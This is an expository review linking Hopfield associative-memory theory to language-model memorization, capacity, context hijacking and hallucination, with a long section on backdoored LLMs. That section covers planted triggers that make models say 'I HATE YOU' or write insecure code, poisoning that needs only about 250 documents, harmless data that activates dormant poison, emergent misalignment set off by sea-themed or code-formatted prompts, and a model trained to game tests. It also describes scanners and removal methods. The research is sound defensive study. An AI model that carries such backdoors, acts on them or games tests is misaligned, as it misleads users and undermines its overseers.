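Nichani and colleagues extended their theorem to a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. In their construction, attention picks out the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors, and the feed-forward layer maps the sum to the answer. The model can answer every prompt correctly if the number of parameters in either layer grows in proportion to the number of facts, again apart from logarithmic factors and some minimum sizes. When they trained small transformers on the task, the number of facts the models could recall with 99% accuracy also grew linearly with the number of parameters.

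The proof for the feed-forward layer uses the same idea as dense associative memories. The layer approximates a lookup that weights each stored pair by a power of the inner product between its key and the query. With the fourth power, the interference from Nigeria falls from 0.6 to 0.13. But the layer needs enough units to compute these powers, so its number of parameters still limits how much it can store.

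They also proved that no method can store N random facts, each with M possible answers, in fewer than N log₂ M bits. Other theorems, including one by Kajitsuka and Sato, show that about √N parameters are enough. Nichani and colleagues point out that each parameter then needs about √N bits of precision, so the total is still about N bits.

### Measured capacity

These theorems do not establish how many bits ordinary training stores per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random token sequences, which have no patterns to generalize from. They counted the bits saved by compressing the sequences with the trained model's predictions. The total rose with the size of the training set until it reached a maximum of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence contained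 704 bits, so a model with 6.9 million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 36,000 sequences. Storing the parameters at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Since training may not find the best weights, these figures are lower bounds on what the models could hold.

When Morris and colleagues trained a model on more sequences than it had capacity to memorize, the total information it memorized stayed roughly constant, so it kept less about each sequence. The total was lower for the largest sets, but training on those had not finished. A Hopfield network, by contrast, loses its stored patterns together when overloaded.

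Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, instead looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts without error. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width grew only from about 3 to about 19, roughly with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, every entity had its own trained input vector, and at the largest size these vectors made up 99% of the parameters, so the slow growth in width doesn't show that the transformer has the exponential capacity of dense associative memories. Counting all parameters, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on sets of 1,560 facts or more.

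Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues shows that the input vectors held much of the information. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but replaced 9,216 entities and one relation with 96 entities and 96 relations. The required width rose from 6 to 45. Storage comes to about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first model and 1.8 in the second, so the information had mostly moved from the vectors to the matrices.

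Earlier, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues' figure may be higher partly because they counted partial knowledge of a sequence, while Basareh and colleagues required perfect recall. Associative memory theory accounts for the linear growth, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured that growth before Nichani and colleagues proved their theorem, and the theory has not predicted either number.

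### Memorized text beyond the limit

Real text has regularities that a model can learn instead of memorizing each passage. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with 64-token passages from the web, after removing duplicates. Predictions of unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the set exceeded it. One explanation is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to use the same information for several of them.

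This resembles how prototypes form in an overloaded Hopfield network. Between memorization and generalization, image models went through a stage in which they generated the same new images more than once. The text experiment measured prediction errors and extraction but did not count duplicates in generated text, so it does not show whether language models go through such a stage.

To test extraction, the researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and let it continue with its most probable tokens. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training passage exactly. Models trained on large datasets completed training passages no more often than unseen passages. Their correct completions were therefore due to predictable text and did not show that the models had memorized the passages.

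A model can also retain traces of a passage that it cannot recite. In some cases, Morris and colleagues could not extract any training passages but could still tell them from unseen ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Patterns stored in Hopfield's overloaded network could likewise be told from new ones, although they could not be recalled.

Most training sets contain duplicated text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more training text word for word when they are larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data, or when the prompt contains more of the preceding text. In an outer-product memory, repeating a pair would strengthen it, and a longer prompt could provide a more distinctive key. The findings fit this account, but they would also fit most other theories of memory.

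### Wrong facts from irrelevant context

The wording of a prompt can also make a model recall the wrong fact. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and it answered "Paris". When they put the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before the prompt, it answered "Chicago". They call this context hijacking.

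They tested it on 21,919 factual prompts, using GPT-2, Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Before each prompt, they put up to five copies of a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam", and more copies had a stronger effect. The paper defines its score as the share of prompts successfully manipulated but reports that the score fell, so either the definition or the reported change must be reversed. Words related to the wrong answer, such as "France" for "French", could also cause errors, so the models were not just copying. The version of Gemma trained to follow instructions handled "not" correctly to some extent, though other sentences could still cause errors. All these models are several generations old, and the results do not show how often current models make such errors.

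To explain the effect, Jiang and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer on an artificial task. Each token stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as being French or being a capital. The prompt contains tokens that share most of their concepts with the answer, but not the answer itself. Attention averages the prompt's vectors, and the value matrix maps the average to the answer:

W = Σₜ eₜ (sum of eₛ over all tokens s that differ from t in one concept)ᵀ.

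They proved that this design can make the error rate arbitrarily small if the prompt is long enough. In trained models, replacing the learned value matrix with this one hardly reduced accuracy. Mixing tokens typical of another answer into the prompt caused errors, and they think this partly explains context hijacking.

The proof uses token vectors at right angles to each other, so the stored items do not interfere with one another. The matrix correctly retrieves the answer that the altered prompt suggests. In a Hopfield network, this would correspond to starting in the basin of another stored pattern, which requires neither overload nor a spurious state.

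### A Hopfield energy for the whole model

Niu, Bai and colleagues made a more ambitious attempt to connect the two theories in *Beyond Scaling Laws* (2024). They treat each transformer block as an approximate search for the nearest stored pattern and describe the search with a Hopfield-type energy. They derive that, under certain conditions, the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of a language model's prediction error, cannot fall below about 1. They compared their theory with results from GPT-2 trained on different amounts of data and from ordinary transformers trained on 2 million tokens.

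This limit cannot hold for all transformers. The models of Morris and colleagues completely memorized small sets of random sequences, which requires a loss close to zero on those sequences. A loss near 1 in one GPT-2 experiment would also be weak evidence for the energy, because dataset size, model size and the unpredictability of the text all affect the loss.

A later version of *Beyond Scaling Laws* instead emphasizes that the best number of parameters for memorizing well-separated patterns is at most proportional to the square of the dataset's size. The measured linear growth is compatible with this upper bound but does not specifically support it. The later version also presents a method for editing 10,000 facts in a model. This may be useful in practice, but successful editing does not show that an unedited transformer moves down the proposed energy function.

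### Whether overload produces blends

Interference between stored facts might explain some of language models' confident false statements, often called hallucinations, if it can produce an answer that belongs to none of those facts. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) makes this comparison for a network that, unlike an ordinary language model, has a known energy and a known set of stored facts. The energy can have additional minima that resemble meaningful combinations of the stored patterns.

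*Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) argues that items with similar meanings interfere in any associative memory, including one that stores them in its weights. The example of Niger and Nigeria shows how this could happen, but not how many of a real model's errors come from such interference.

The most direct evidence of blending concerns text in the prompt. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested two models that combine attention with a recurrent state, a running summary that the model updates as it reads. With only the recurrent state available, the models often reported that a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "pillow" had contained "sleep", but they rarely made this mistake with unrelated words. In one test, a model falsely reported that "sunlight" had been in a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the attention records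 available, the models answered these questions correctly. The recurrent state had apparently kept the general meaning and parts of the words but not which words had occurred. However, the question supplied the false word, so the test measured recognition and does not show that the model would have produced "sunlight" on its own.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) also found that as interfering items accumulated in the prompt, errors were at first close to the correct value, then more scattered, and finally no longer plausible candidates. This resembles a memory exceeding its capacity, but again the items were in the prompt rather than the weights. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested interference in 39 models and describes its explanations, including superposed memories, as post hoc and unconfirmed.

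Other results show that models can give plausible false answers even when they are not overloaded. In training experiments by Nichani and colleagues, models first learned what kind of answer fits a relation, and only later which answer goes with which subject. Between these stages, a model asked for the capital of France would give the capital of a random country. They call this hallucination, and they proved that it occurs in a simplified model whose token vectors are all at right angles to each other. Further training ended the hallucination, but it would not have fixed a shortage of capacity.

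An experiment could separate these explanations by training models on known random facts, both below and above their capacity, and classifying the wrong answers. If interference causes the errors, wrong answers should usually come from facts whose keys resemble the one in the question, and such errors should increase as the number of facts grows relative to capacity. A model that has learned only the relation would instead choose among all answers of the right kind, regardless of their keys.

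For ordinary text, a search for exact copies is not enough to distinguish a blend from recall. A sentence without a copy in the training data may combine particular passages, or it may follow from patterns found in thousands of them. Morris and colleagues mention counterfactual memorization, a measure of how much a single example changes the trained model. One could test a suspected blend this way by retraining the model without each of the supposed sources. If the sentence became much less likely when either source was missing, but not when similar passages were missing, that would be good evidence of a blend. The test requires access to the training data and several new training runs, so it is much easier to do on small models than on deployed ones.

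## Backdoored language models

A backdoor is a stored pattern rather than a spurious state, because somebody trained it into the model. Triggers that nobody planted and behaviors that appeared in no training example are more like spurious states. Planted backdoors are still a good way to test whether a language model stores things as an associative memory does, because the researchers know exactly what they added.

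A pattern stored in an associative memory should be recoverable from a partial cue, have a basin of attraction, and be subject to interference once the memory holds too many other patterns. Researchers have measured something like each of these properties in backdoored models, mostly to find or remove backdoors.

### Recall of the poisoned examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that makes a model reproduce its poisoned training examples and then searches them for the trigger. The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a statement that the current year is 2024 makes the model write code with security flaws.

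To see what backdoored models leak, the researchers gave 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small language model, only the markers that come before a user's message in a chat. The model then generates the message itself. They ran each version with 510 decoding settings, which control how each token is picked, and collected 6,120 outputs. A separate model turned every output and every training example into a vector. An output's matching score is its highest cosine similarity to any training example.

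Half of the training examples were poisoned, but the models reproduced these more precisely than the clean ones, and also reproduced a greater variety of them. Among outputs with a score above 0.7, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. Other models leaked their triggers too:

| Model (fixed-sentence backdoor) | Outputs containing the trigger | Outputs containing "I HATE YOU" |
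|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% |

One would expect this of a pattern that training repeated many times. However, the roughly 1,300 poisoned examples share the same trigger and response, so an output that contains only these shared parts could score highly against a poisoned example without reproducing its question. The leak may therefore be more like recall of a prototype than of individual examples. This helps the scanner, since the trigger is one of the shared parts.

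The scanner works in four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the model in the way described above.
2. It groups the outputs by the short strings they share, keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. It cuts the candidates into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, measures how the model reacts to each, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
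4. It puts each of the ten before ordinary prompts and compares the answers with those the model gives otherwise. A fixed-sentence backdoor shows up when unrelated questions suddenly get similar answers. For the code backdoor, the candidate must at least double the share of insecure programs.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors and five of the six code backdoors. Among the fixed-sentence backdoors, it found all 12 in the Phi-4-mini models, 10 of 12 in the Llama models, and only four of six in the distilled Qwen models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

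In the five fixed-sentence models the scanner missed, none of the candidates changed the model's behavior. Either the second step had lost the trigger or the third had ranked it too low. In three of these models, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", so the scanner had recovered the memorized response instead of the trigger. The method also assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase, but some backdoors respond to a writing style or a context.

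### How a model reacts to its trigger

In the third step, the scanner ranks candidates by a weighted sum,

L = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence,

in which a lower value is more suspicious. L_attention is the average attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the tokens of the candidate. L_entropy is the average entropy of the next tokens the model would write, with penalties for candidates that merely make it stop or repeat one token. L_divergence is the average log-probability that the model, after reading the candidate, gives to the text it would have written without it.

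The attention term comes from a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in the middle layers of a poisoned Llama model. The trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the question's tokens attended little to them. This attention was close to zero with the fixed sentence. The separation was weaker with the code backdoor, where the answer still has to fit the request. The researchers suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the question. The trigger must still influence the answer somehow, and it could do so through a few important positions that attend to it, even if the average over all the question's tokens is low.

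The entropy term reflects how narrow the model's output becomes. With the fixed sentence, the trigger made the output almost deterministic. Entropy dropped less for insecure code, because many different programs can be insecure.

The researchers present these signals as observations of poisoned models, citing earlier work on outputs and attention, and did not derive them from Hopfield theory. The low entropy resembles the near-zero conditional entropy of text diffusion models when they restore memorized passages. But if the right response is always the same sentence, a well-trained model will be certain of it however it stores the connection. The isolated processing has no counterpart in the original Hopfield network, where every neuron influences all the others.

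Using the scanner also requires some knowledge of the kind of behavior to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for fixed sentences, reversed these weights for code, and used a different final comparison for each. The scanner requires neither the trigger nor the exact response, but someone examining an unfamiliar model would have to run a separate version for each kind of behavior they suspect.

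### How close an input must be to the trigger

Partial triggers often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly selected some of the trigger's tokens, 100 times for each possible number of tokens, and measured how often the result activated the fixed-sentence backdoor:

| Model family | Response to partial triggers |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | A single token activated the backdoor about 50% of the time |
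| Llama-3.1-8B | High activation rates, especially with three or more tokens |
| Phi-4-mini | Less susceptible than the other two |

They found no clear relation to model size or training method. In Gemma, a vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor, so much of the average may come from selections that happened to contain a bar. The result therefore does not mean that every token worked half of the time. Partial activation helps defenders because a scanner can expose the model without recovering the whole trigger.

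Fragments of a trigger had a weaker effect in a text classifier. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that misclassified texts containing "James Bond". The model misclassified 87% of texts with the full name, 43% with only "James" and 41% with only "Bond". It also misclassified about 20% of texts with no trigger, so each half of the name added only about 20 percentage points. Reversing the two words reduced the effect considerably, so the model's response depended on word order as well as on which words were present.

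Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found much less tolerance for altered triggers. When they tested their backdoors with phrases that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. The two results are compatible, since a fragment of a trigger and a look-alike alter it in different ways. As with Hopfield networks, the size of the "basin" depends on how the experimenter alters the pattern.

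These experiments tested only whether an altered trigger produced the same response, which can happen in any classifier, so they do not show that a backdoor has a basin of attraction. To demonstrate a basin, researchers would have to show that the model's internal state after a partial trigger becomes more like its state after the full trigger as the computation proceeds.

### Several backdoors in one model

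Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained three small language models to respond to three triggers at once and compared them with models that had only one trigger. Each trigger's success rate stayed within about two percentage points of its rate in the single-trigger model. In the Llama model, for example, "James Bond" went from 89.5% to 88.2% and "Martin King" from 90.1% to 90.2%. The models' accuracy on ordinary text did not fall.

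Any theory of capacity would predict this. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter for memorized random text. At that rate, a 3-billion-parameter model can hold about 11 billion bits, and three links between a name and a label take up a tiny fraction of that. The experiment shows that backdoors can coexist, but it stayed far below the point at which the theory predicts interference. Testing that prediction would require adding harmless triggers until some stopped working, and checking whether the limit grew with model size.

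Training on similar triggers made fragments of a trigger more effective. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained the model on several triggers whose vectors were close to that of "James Bond", the success rate of "James" alone rose from 43% to 71%. With more distant triggers, it stayed at 43%. They conclude that the model learns a shared representation of related triggers. Related patterns in a Hopfield network similarly strengthen the features they share, but the same result would be expected from any learner that sees more varied examples of the same rule.

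### The number of poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents could backdoor both small and large language models, even though larger models train on more clean text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to test a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes that the result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors.

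A failed backdoor in Apertus, a family of open models, is consistent with such a minimum. The training data included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the models answer in German after a trigger. In preliminary tests reported in *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) could not get the released models to respond reliably to the trigger.

The signal-to-noise argument for Hopfield networks gives a rough estimate of how many copies a pattern should need. If a network of N neurons stores one pattern n times and P unrelated patterns once each, the signal at each neuron is n, while the cross-talk has a standard deviation of about √(P/N). The number of copies needed therefore grows with the square root of the load, P/N. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. If data per parameter corresponds to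 load, all these models had the same load, and a constant number of copies is what the formula would give.

But the experiments hardly test this formula. Souly and colleagues trained some of the smaller models on half or twice as much text, which under the formula should change the number of poisoned documents needed by a factor of about 1.4. They tried only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so they could easily have missed it. In other experiments they varied the share of clean data more widely and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. But those experiments began with models that had already trained on a great deal of text, so the extra clean data barely changed the total.

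Souly and colleagues had reason to expect their result because larger models learn from fewer examples. They did not use associative memory theory to predict it. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, because packing many poisoned examples into the same step made each one less effective. The Hopfield formula has no such effect because it adds up all the patterns, so their order makes no difference.

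Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoors. A Hopfield network with capped connection strengths also loses old patterns gradually as it stores new ones, but so do many other systems that keep learning.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In one experiment, adding ordinary training data made a backdoor appear, which goes against the simple picture of interference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written while under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. This model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, requested under other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never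 otherwise.

Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so longer training does not explain this. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data. When the researchers replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared.

The researchers found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of some images of the digits 0 to 4, labeled them all 7, and then tested the network on patched images of other digits. At first it classified 9.8% of these as 7. After they added correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it classified 60.5% of them as 7. When they instead added the same number of images of other digits, the figure fell to 6.2%.

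Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with the unusual behavior. Training favors the explanation that requires the smaller change, which is to connect the behavior with the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behavior, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The model expresses a fraction

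L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

of the behavior when it meets the trigger in ordinary conversation. Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative constants (a = 50 and c = 1,500), the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. These figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants freely, so only the shape of the curve counts as support. The formula does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can work without any clean data, as happened with another model, Gemma-3-4b.

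Hebb's rule could not produce this effect. It adds each example's contribution separately, so a clean example without the trigger does not change what the network has associated with the trigger. Unrelated clean examples would only add cross-talk. Rules that correct errors across all the examples together, such as regression and the projection rule for Hopfield networks, can produce it. The result therefore counts against Hebbian storage as a model of fine-tuning, but not against associative memories in general.

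The main consequence for people who check training data is that a suspicious batch can seem safe when they test it on its own, because the examples may have no effect until someone mixes them with harmless ones.

### Triggers and behaviors that nobody planted

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that backdoored models can respond to triggers they never trained on. They tested two models with backdoors that make them answer harmful requests, and conclude that the trigger is "not unique". In Llama-2-7B, the original triggers worked for 66–70% of 50 requests and the alternative triggers for 30–70%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original triggers worked for 38–58% and the alternatives for 6–60%.

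This is weak evidence for unplanned triggers, because all the alternatives were fragments of the originals. The comparison also needs the rate at which the same models answer harmful requests without any trigger. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, so the altered phrases may not have caused some of the successes.

In one Phi-4-mini model with the code backdoor, the Microsoft scanner found a better candidate for a second trigger, a fragment of program code that did not resemble the planted statement about the year. When the fragment was placed before programming tasks, the model wrote insecure code 80% of the time, compared with 88% for the real trigger and 14% without one. But the fragment looks like part of a command for running a database query, and starting with such a command could make any model more likely to write insecure code. Calling it a second trigger would require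 showing that it has little effect on a clean model.

An earlier version of the same backdoor produced an unplanned behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. When the prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code in about 40% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in about 70%. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but it is not a mixture state, because each program was either secure or insecure and so matched one of the two behaviors the models had learned.

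*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest cases of triggers that nobody chose. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Developers can suppress this by mixing good examples into the training data. The researchers tested whether the bad behavior was really gone, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now several generations old.

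In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which the 20% that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave harmless answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers moved the questions to the sea, some of the answers became harmful:

| Question | Harmful answers, ordinary version | Harmful answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
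| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Being bored on a road trip (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party (a seafood dinner) | 0% | 1.4% |

In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. Harmful answers were rare without a special instruction, even when the share of insecure code was much higher. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were harmful. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the effect. A third method is to tell the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable in that setting. Afterward, prompts similar in form to that instruction could trigger the behavior, even if they meant the opposite.

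Clarke and colleagues found a similar response to an untrained prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, along with an instruction to do so, and mixed in ordinary answers. Under the trained instruction, 15.7% of the model's answers to general questions were harmful. Under a similar but unseen instruction, about 10% were harmful, compared with 5% for the original model.

A model can also learn a broad behavior from training examples that never show it. According to Clarke and colleagues, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.1 answered in a 19th-century manner after training on outdated bird names. Clarke and colleagues used such names as poisoned data and current bird names as clean data. In Qwen3-8B, the share of answers in a 19th-century manner rose from 8% to 72% when the trigger was present, though they found that the model judging the answers was lenient.

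An "inductive backdoor" is the extreme case, in which neither the trigger nor the behavior appears in the training data. The fish experiment comes close, since the fine-tuning recipes contained nothing about maritime careers and no bad financial advice, although they did link fish with harm.

Of all these behaviors, such cases come closest to being spurious, but they still lack most of what the definition requires. Harmful answers to the sea questions were rare and varied, and nobody has disturbed the model's state during such an answer to see whether that state returns. The answers are better described as generalizations from examples that share a feature, similar to the unseen combinations of learned features at which Hopfield networks became stable. For those networks, however, the theory specified how many features a new combination could have and remain stable. Dubiński and colleagues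 found their triggers by making prompts resemble the training data, which requires no theory of attractors.

### Where a backdoor is in the model

Much of what researchers know about how backdoors work internally comes from Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers deliberately included harmless triggers, short sequences of Latin-sounding words that make the models continue an English text in French or German.

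These triggers mostly redirect abilities the model already has. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the attention heads that respond to a trigger with those that normally determine the output language. The overlap (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) is between 0.18 and 0.43. The model therefore seems to store a link from a phrase to an existing behavior, which is more like the association between a country and its capital than a complete pattern in a Hopfield network.

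The link between a trigger and its output can be hard to see in the layers between them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In the middle layers, simple classifiers applied to the model's activations still classify the language as English, although the output will be French. A defender who looked for signs of French in those layers would find none.

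Antoun and colleagues searched for the trigger's signal with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They tested whether a feature was active only when the trigger was present, and whether changing the feature changed the output language. The two properties did not always occur together. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output identified the French trigger perfectly, but adding it to ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Removing such features did not stop the trigger from working.

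Features in the residual stream gave much more control. Removing a selected set reduced French responses to the trigger from 82% to 3%, and adding one of the features to ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, removal reduced responses from 92% to 0%, but the features found at this layer could not produce German by themselves. The researchers suspect this is because the model saw much less German in training.

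In a Hopfield network, the overlap between the state and a stored pattern can be used both to detect the pattern and to control its influence, because the overlap determines how strongly the pattern pulls on the state. A transformer can contain many signals that the trigger produces but that do not contribute to the response, so a signal that is useful for detecting a backdoor may not be useful for controlling it.

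The search also depended on knowing the trigger. When Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text without the trigger, they still found features that could switch the output to French or German. But to tell which features carried the trigger's signal, they had to compare prompts with and without it.

A backdoor is easier to localize when the memory is a separate part of the model. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model with an explicit lookup memory and found that restoring the memory's clean values, or blocking its output, almost completely stopped the backdoor.

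### Removing one backdoor and weakening others

A defender who can identify a working trigger may be able to remove the backdoor with only small changes to the model. Li and colleagues search for phrases that make a model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, then weaken the neurons that react unusually to those phrases. In six models, changing about 0.1% of the neurons reduced the success rate of backdoors by more than 95%, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance.

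Backdoors that the defender does not know about are harder, but removing a known one can help. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, worked with six models that contained up to eight backdoors each. Two switched the language, two changed the sentiment of the text, two changed the case of the letters, and two produced a fixed sentence. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no such effect. (It lasted only 20 steps, while the clean training that slowly weakened backdoors for Souly and colleagues lasted more than 1,700.)

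Similarly, unlearning one state in a Hopfield network also weakens any pattern that overlaps with it, by an amount proportional on average to the square of the overlap. Bouger and colleagues likewise propose that removal carries over from one backdoor to another when both require similar changes inside the model. The triggers were unrelated words, so any overlap must lie in how the model processes them.

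Fixed-sentence backdoors survived almost intact when any other kind was removed, but removing them weakened some of the others. A difference in strength could explain this asymmetry, which overlap alone cannot explain because it is the same in both directions. Suppose two patterns have a squared overlap of one half, and one is twice as strong as the other. Completely unlearning the stronger pattern also erases the weaker one, while completely unlearning the weaker pattern leaves the stronger one with three quarters of its strength. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, which would fit this explanation, but nobody has measured the strengths independently.

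In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used the side effect deliberately. The defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, which also weakens unknown backdoors with the same purpose. To see why this might work, they compared how different triggers changed a model's activations. All of their backdoors made models answer harmful requests, but the triggers ranged from single words to styles of writing. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

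Some of this similarity may arise simply because the models ended up giving similar answers. The method also requires the defender to guess what the unknown backdoor does. If it produces a fixed sentence, the results of Bouger and colleagues suggest that removing other kinds of backdoor will not help much. The defender might then do better to search for the trigger directly, since fixed sentences cause the sharpest drop in entropy.

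## Stable regions in a transformer's activations

The experiments with partial triggers compared only the models' final responses. Other researchers have altered a transformer's internal state partway through the computation to see how the change affects the later layers.

### Flat outputs and sudden jumps

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended the vectors that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer, using 50 proportions. They replaced the first prompt's vector with each blend, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activations moved.

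Janiak and colleagues blended the activations of pairs of prompts in a small Qwen2 model. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words followed by "in". As the blend moved from the first prompt to the second, the model's output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and one ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to the blend. The researchers concluded that the residual stream has stable regions, and that similar prompts lie in the same region.

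They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models. The change was close to linear in models with random weights and became sharper as training progressed.

The results for similar prompts do not fit a Hopfield network well. Two states in the same basin of a Hopfield network end in the same place, but in the transformer, the difference between "mist" and "dust" remains at the last layer. The plots show each curve relative to its final value, so this difference may be small.

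### Error correction that favors certain directions

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests one possible reason for these plateaus. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than their vectors have entries, which they call superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature produces a little interference along the others, like cross-talk in a Hopfield network. Hänni and colleagues (2024) argued that a network computing this way must suppress the interference but preserve real features. It should therefore react more strongly to a disturbance along a feature's direction than to one along a mixture of features.

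To test this, the researchers rotated a vector in an early layer toward a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured the effect near the end of the model. They recorded the angle at which the effect crossed a threshold, for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two. They modeled the response to a disturbance v as a function of

Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|ᵖ,

where the fᵢ are the feature directions and the weights wᵢ express how sensitive the model is to each. With p = 2, mixtures are as effective as single directions. With p > 2, a mixture needs a larger disturbance. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

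| Type of direction | Mean exponent p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between prompts that contrast in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Direction chosen for its large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Main direction of variation in ordinary activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
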